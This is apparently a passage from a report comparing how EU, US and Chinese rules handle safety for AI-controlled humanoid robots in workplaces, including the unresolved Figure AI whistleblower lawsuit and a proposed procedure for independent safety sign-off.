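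The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a *safety component*, which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as decided by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for efficiency, convenience or automation does not. A supplier could sell a person detector as a way to avoid needless stops, and the plant might then rely on it to protect people. The definition still covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, which might include such a detector and possibly the learned policy. The plant should get the intended purpose in writing before it removes a fence. If it retrains the policy itself, it should also ask whether it has taken on the manufacturer's duties.

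### Employers in the United States and graded robots in China

American law places more responsibility on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Most of the details come from consensus standards, which industry committees write and which are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, the current robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, was published in October 2025. It adopts ISO 10218:2025 with American additions, including material on the responsibilities of the robot's user.

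Under this standard, the integrator is mainly responsible for the assessment and has to repeat it if the plant moves the invented robot to another aisle. A technical report on legged robots, TR R15.108, is meant to help with the danger of falls until ISO 25785-1 is ready. Robot Today presents the report as available guidance, but Agility Robotics, which contributes to the work, says it is still in preparation. A buyer should check whether it is available before accepting it as evidence.

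China's approach starts with the robot rather than the workplace. According to Robot Today, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented HEIS 2026, a standard system for humanoid robots and AI-controlled machines, on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it. Its six parts cover common terms, computing and AI training, components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. Each robot receives an intelligence grade from 1 to 5, which it keeps wherever it works.

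Such a grade could help a buyer compare robots, and the attention to training data fills a gap in the American standard. But a grade assigned before the robot leaves its maker can't reflect a blind corner or a damp floor in the buyer's plant. The system also includes targets for mean time between failures, which measures how often the robot breaks down, not how often it endangers people while working properly. Robot Today calls HEIS a complete national standard, though its description better fits a framework for many standards. In the United States, the integrator would have to assess a graded robot as if it had no grade.

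| | Main text | Who carries most of the duty | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| United States | General duty to keep the workplace safe; ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Employer and integrator | Duty in force; standard published but voluntary |
| China | HEIS 2026 | Manufacturer | Presented in February 2026 |

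None of these systems appears to set a minimum number of trial hours. People decide when a robot has run for long enough, and they can disagree.

### The dispute at Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoids, is in court over a disagreement of this sort. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

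Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports that Gruendel further alleges he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Gruendel also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it in the month its funding round closed. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports that this round valued Figure at $39 billion.

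Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. Gruendel is seeking a jury trial and damages, including punitive damages. As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published reports of a ruling or settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

If it is true that the people who wanted to sell the robot could rewrite the safety plan that outsiders were relying on, that is more serious than the claim that the robot could fracture a skull. The skull claim made most of the headlines, but it is the least surprising allegation. Many industrial robots could fracture a skull, which is why they work behind fences.

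A plant can guard against that without knowing who is right about Figure. For the invented robot, the production manager can request each new stage, but a safety engineer who does not report to that manager has to sign for it. Either the engineer or the workers' safety representative can send the robot back a stage at once, without asking anyone. The release document records the policy version, layout and trial hours on which the decision was based, and the hazards that still have no remedy. Any objection stays attached to the document in the objector's own words.
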